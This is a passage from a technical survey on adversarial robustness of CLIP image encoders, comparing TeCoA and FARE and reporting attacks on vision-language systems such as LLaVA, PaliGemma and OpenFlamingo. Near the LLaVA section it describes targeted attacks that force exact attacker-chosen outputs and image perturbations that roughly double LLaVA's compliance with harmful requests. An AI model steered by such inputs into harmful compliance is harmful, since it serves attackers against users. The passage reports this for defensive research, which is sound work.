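This is 0.71 for vectors at right angles but only 0.32 when $c$ is 0.8. The paper's remedy is to spread the text vectors apart before training. With a frozen encoder, spreading them would not help by itself, because the margin depends on the direction of the difference between two rows, not its length.

### Two ways to harden the image encoder

Other methods keep the text as it is and fine-tune the image encoder. Ordinary adversarial training destroys CLIP's zero-shot ability because it breaks the match between pictures and text, as *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025) explains. Mao and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, proposed TeCoA, which keeps the text vectors as the head throughout training:

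$$\min_g \sum_i \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} -\log \frac{e^{f_{y_i}(x_i+\delta)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(x_i+\delta)}}.$$

Mao and colleagues use a task attack and a task loss, with the class names of the training set as the only head. They report that robustness improved by an average of over 31 points across ImageNet and 15 other datasets.

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, proposed FARE, which leaves out both the text and the labels:

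$$\min_g \sum_i \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big\| g(x_i+\delta) - g_0(x_i) \big\|_2^2,$$

where $g_0$ is the released encoder. FARE resembles DeACL, which also ties a new encoder to a frozen one, but it needs only one term. The attacker may choose $\delta = 0$, so a small loss means that the clean features have hardly moved either.

A small loss also protects every head that words can make. For any text $t$,

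$$\big|\cos(g(x'), \psi(t)) - \cos(g_0(x), \psi(t))\big| \;\le\; \frac{2\,\|g(x') - g_0(x)\|_2}{\|g_0(x)\|_2}.$$

Schlarmann and colleagues prove this for the same picture in both encoders, but their proof also works if $x'$ is an attacked version of $x$. If the original features have length 10 and the new ones lie within 0.5 of them, no score changes by more than 0.1. So a class that led by more than 0.2 stays ahead, however the text describing the classes is worded.

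TeCoA's loss gives no such protection to texts outside its training set. It also doesn't depend on the length of the feature vector, so training may change that length arbitrarily. This doesn't affect zero-shot classification, but it can harm systems that use the features without rescaling them.

### What carries over to other class names

Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder on ImageNet with both methods, at budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. They then attacked each encoder through text heads for ImageNet and 13 other datasets, using two of AutoAttack's four attacks. The table gives accuracy in percent.

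| Encoder (training budget) | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 4/255 | Other datasets, clean | Other datasets, 2/255 | Other datasets, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 74.9 | 0.0 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA (2/255) | 80.2 | 37.3 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE (2/255) | 74.2 | 16.6 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 75.2 | 44.3 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE (4/255) | 70.4 | 33.3 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

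TeCoA does better on ImageNet, whose class names were used to build the head it was trained with. On the other datasets, FARE's clean accuracy is about 7 points higher, but its advantage under attack is much less clear. Its half-point lead in the last column comes almost entirely from PCAM, a set of tissue images with two classes. FARE scores 50% there with or without an attack, which is what a model would score by giving every image the same label. Without PCAM, FARE averages 31.0% and TeCoA 30.9%.

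Trained at 4/255, TeCoA keeps 59% of its clean accuracy under attack on both ImageNet and the other datasets, so in that sense what it learned through one head carried over. The comparison is rough because the datasets have different numbers of classes. The main loss is in clean accuracy, and it is largest on tasks that need distinctions ImageNet's class names mostly don't make. Clean accuracy fell from 77.9% to 37.9% on car models and from 79.2% to 38.4% on flower species, but by only 5 or 6 points on STL10 and on sketches of ImageNet objects. FARE lost less on the cars and flowers, with clean accuracy of 63.8% and 58.1%.

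A comparison on the smaller ViT-B/32 encoder shows that the gains from training with one head can be specific to that head. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) notes that the original TeCoA used only two PGD steps, at a budget of 1/255. Schlarmann and colleagues retrained it with ten steps and other improved settings. Robust accuracy at 1/255 rose from 35.8% to 53.2% on ImageNet, but the average on the other datasets stayed at 38.2%. Clean accuracy on ImageNet also rose by nearly 16 points, so much of the gain may be better recognition of ImageNet's classes.

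FARE has a different weakness. Its clean accuracy on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, is 18.3%, compared with 62.6% for the original CLIP and 22.5% for TeCoA. FARE's training used no text, so the class names can't be the cause. More likely, training on ImageNet's everyday photographs preserved only the features needed for that kind of picture. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) reports a similar problem on ImageNet-A, a harder set of photographs, where clean accuracy fell by about 50 points with TeCoA and 45 with FARE. It attributes the drop to the narrow fine-tuning data and makes the encoder robust during pretraining instead.

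These results also bear on the DeACL encoder, which largely withstood the representation attack on CIFAR-10 but kept only 2% accuracy under the task attack. FARE also trains only on feature distances, yet it still classifies a third of ImageNet pictures correctly under a task attack at its training budget. Training on features alone can therefore give some protection against an attacker who uses the head. The DeACL encoder was attacked at twice its training budget, as was the 2/255 version of FARE in the last column of the table, where FARE's accuracy drops from 43.1% to 20.5%. Doubling the budget clearly lowers accuracy, but it probably doesn't explain the whole fall to 2%. The encoders, heads and datasets differ too much to settle the question.

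### Later methods combine text and features

*Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) sorts the successors by what they preserve from the original CLIP. FARE preserves features, PMG-AFT preserves predictions, and AdvFLYP preserves both. The paper's own method limits how far the features may drift and uses the text encoder's responses to set that limit for each image.

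AdvFLYP, from *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), also replaces the class names with pictures and captions from the web. The CLIP paper points out that each step of its pretraining resembles a new classification task with 32,768 classes and one picture per class. Training on captions this way makes the encoder work with a different text head at every step, which addresses TeCoA's dependence on one head fairly directly.

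*Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) combines TeCoA and FARE because TeCoA works through text features and FARE through image features. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) reports gains over FARE, averaged across ImageNet and 14 other datasets, of 2.5% on clean images and 6.4% under 20-step PGD. Both papers evaluate a complete classifier, so a higher score could come from features that are more stable or from features that better match the class texts.

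The last paper also tests attacks on the text alone and on the text and image together. Altering a class text changes a row of $W$, which an attacker can't do when the head is a fixed matrix. Tests that attack only the image don't measure robustness to text attacks, however stable the image encoder is.

### A language model as the head

Many systems that describe pictures or answer questions about them pass the output of an image encoder to a language model. In LLaVA-1.5, a small connecting network links CLIP's ViT-L/14 to a language model with 7 billion parameters. If everything after the encoder counts as the head, the head is more than 20 times larger than the encoder, and training a new one takes far more compute than training a small classifier head.

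Pulfer and colleagues attacked only the encoders of such systems, with the label-free attack described earlier. For CLIP with a text head, top-1 accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newer test set for ImageNet's classes, fell from 55.95% to 0.03%. That is less than the 0.1% expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes. The attack's objective offers a likely explanation. It lowers the cosine similarity with the clean features, which pushes them towards the opposite direction. For features of exactly $-g(x)$, every score changes sign, and the class that had the highest score gets the lowest. (Pulfer and colleagues subtract the mean first, so in practice this holds only roughly.)

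They also attacked PaliGemma, which joins the image encoder SigLIP to the language model Gemma. The attack never ran Gemma. The table shows results for captions on the COCO dataset and for three kinds of question in the VQAv2 dataset. CIDEr measures how closely a caption matches captions written by people, and it can exceed 100.

| Root-mean-square change, in levels out of 255 | Captions, CIDEr | Yes/no questions | Number questions | Other questions |
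|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 131.4 | 95.9% | 72.5% | 76.9% |
| 1.4 | 33.0 | 83.4% | 50.6% | 53.4% |
| 2.5 | 16.4 | 76.0% | 38.7% | 41.6% |
| 4.5 | 3.6 | 67.5% | 25.6% | 28.5% |

The quality of the captions falls sharply, while accuracy on yes/no questions falls much less. This difference is probably weak evidence about the encoder, since the features are equally damaged in both tasks. As with the two-class detectors, guessing gets half the answers right, and a language model can often do better than that from the question alone. Captions are much harder to guess, so they are the better test of damage to the features.

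An attack through the language model can push accuracy below chance. Schlarmann and colleagues used one to reduce LLaVA's accuracy on VQAv2 from 74.5% to 0%. They then replaced LLaVA's encoder with the TeCoA or FARE version, left the rest unchanged, and ran a new attack on each combination at 4/255.

| Encoder in LLaVA | Captions on COCO, clean | Captions, attacked | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, attacked |
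|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 88.3 | 35.3 | 63.2% | 31.7% |
| FARE (4/255) | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3% | 30.5% |

This experiment swaps the encoder and keeps the head, the reverse of the earlier tests. FARE again retains more of the clean performance, as expected, because it keeps the features close to those the language model was trained on. Under attack, it does better on captioning but slightly worse on question answering.

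When a new encoder repairs a system, the fault may still have been in the head, since a better head might have repaired it too. Schlarmann and colleagues provide stronger evidence that the encoder was at fault by testing a second system, OpenFlamingo, which joins the same CLIP encoder to a different language model. Images crafted to attack OpenFlamingo lowered LLaVA's caption score from 115.5 to 25.5, and images crafted to attack LLaVA lowered OpenFlamingo's from 79.7 to 8.3. The two systems share only the encoder, so the attacks must largely have damaged features that both heads use.

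They also tried to make LLaVA output exact sentences of the attacker's choice. With the original encoder, the attack succeeded in all 150 attempts at 2/255 after 10,000 steps, but in only 59.3% of them after 500 steps. With either encoder trained at 4/255, the 10,000-step attack never succeeded, even at 4/255.

Some failures come from the language model. Schlarmann and colleagues tested whether an altered image makes LLaVA comply with harmful requests. With the original encoder, LLaVA complied with 12 of 40 requests when the image was unaltered and 24 after an attack at 16/255. With FARE, a robust encoder, it complied with 13 when the image was unaltered and 15 after the attack. FARE removed most of the increase, but it can't be expected to prevent failures that happen without an attack on the image. Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary and warn that a better attack might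 do more harm.

### Classifiers of text

A classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative can also consist of a pretrained language model, which turns each review into a feature vector, and a linear head, which classifies that vector. Measuring the feature margin and exchanging heads work the same way here. Because words can't change in small steps, the attacker replaces PGD on the input with a choice from allowed edits, such as swapping a word for a synonym.

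If the list of edits is finite, an evaluator can check all linear heads at once. The evaluator passes every allowed version $x'$ of every review through the encoder and stores the features. A head is then perfectly robust on these reviews exactly when

$$(W_y - W_j)\cdot g(x') > 0$$

for every version of every review with label $y$ and every other label $j$. These conditions are linear in $W$, so linear programming can decide whether any $W$ meets them all. If none does, even the best linear head must get some version wrong, and if every unedited review can be classified correctly by a single linear head, the edits are to blame.

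Finding a suitable $W$ is less informative, because one almost always exists when there are fewer stored vectors than features. The test therefore needs many reviews. The number of versions also grows quickly when edits can be combined. A ten-word sentence with five possible replacements for each word has about 60 million versions.
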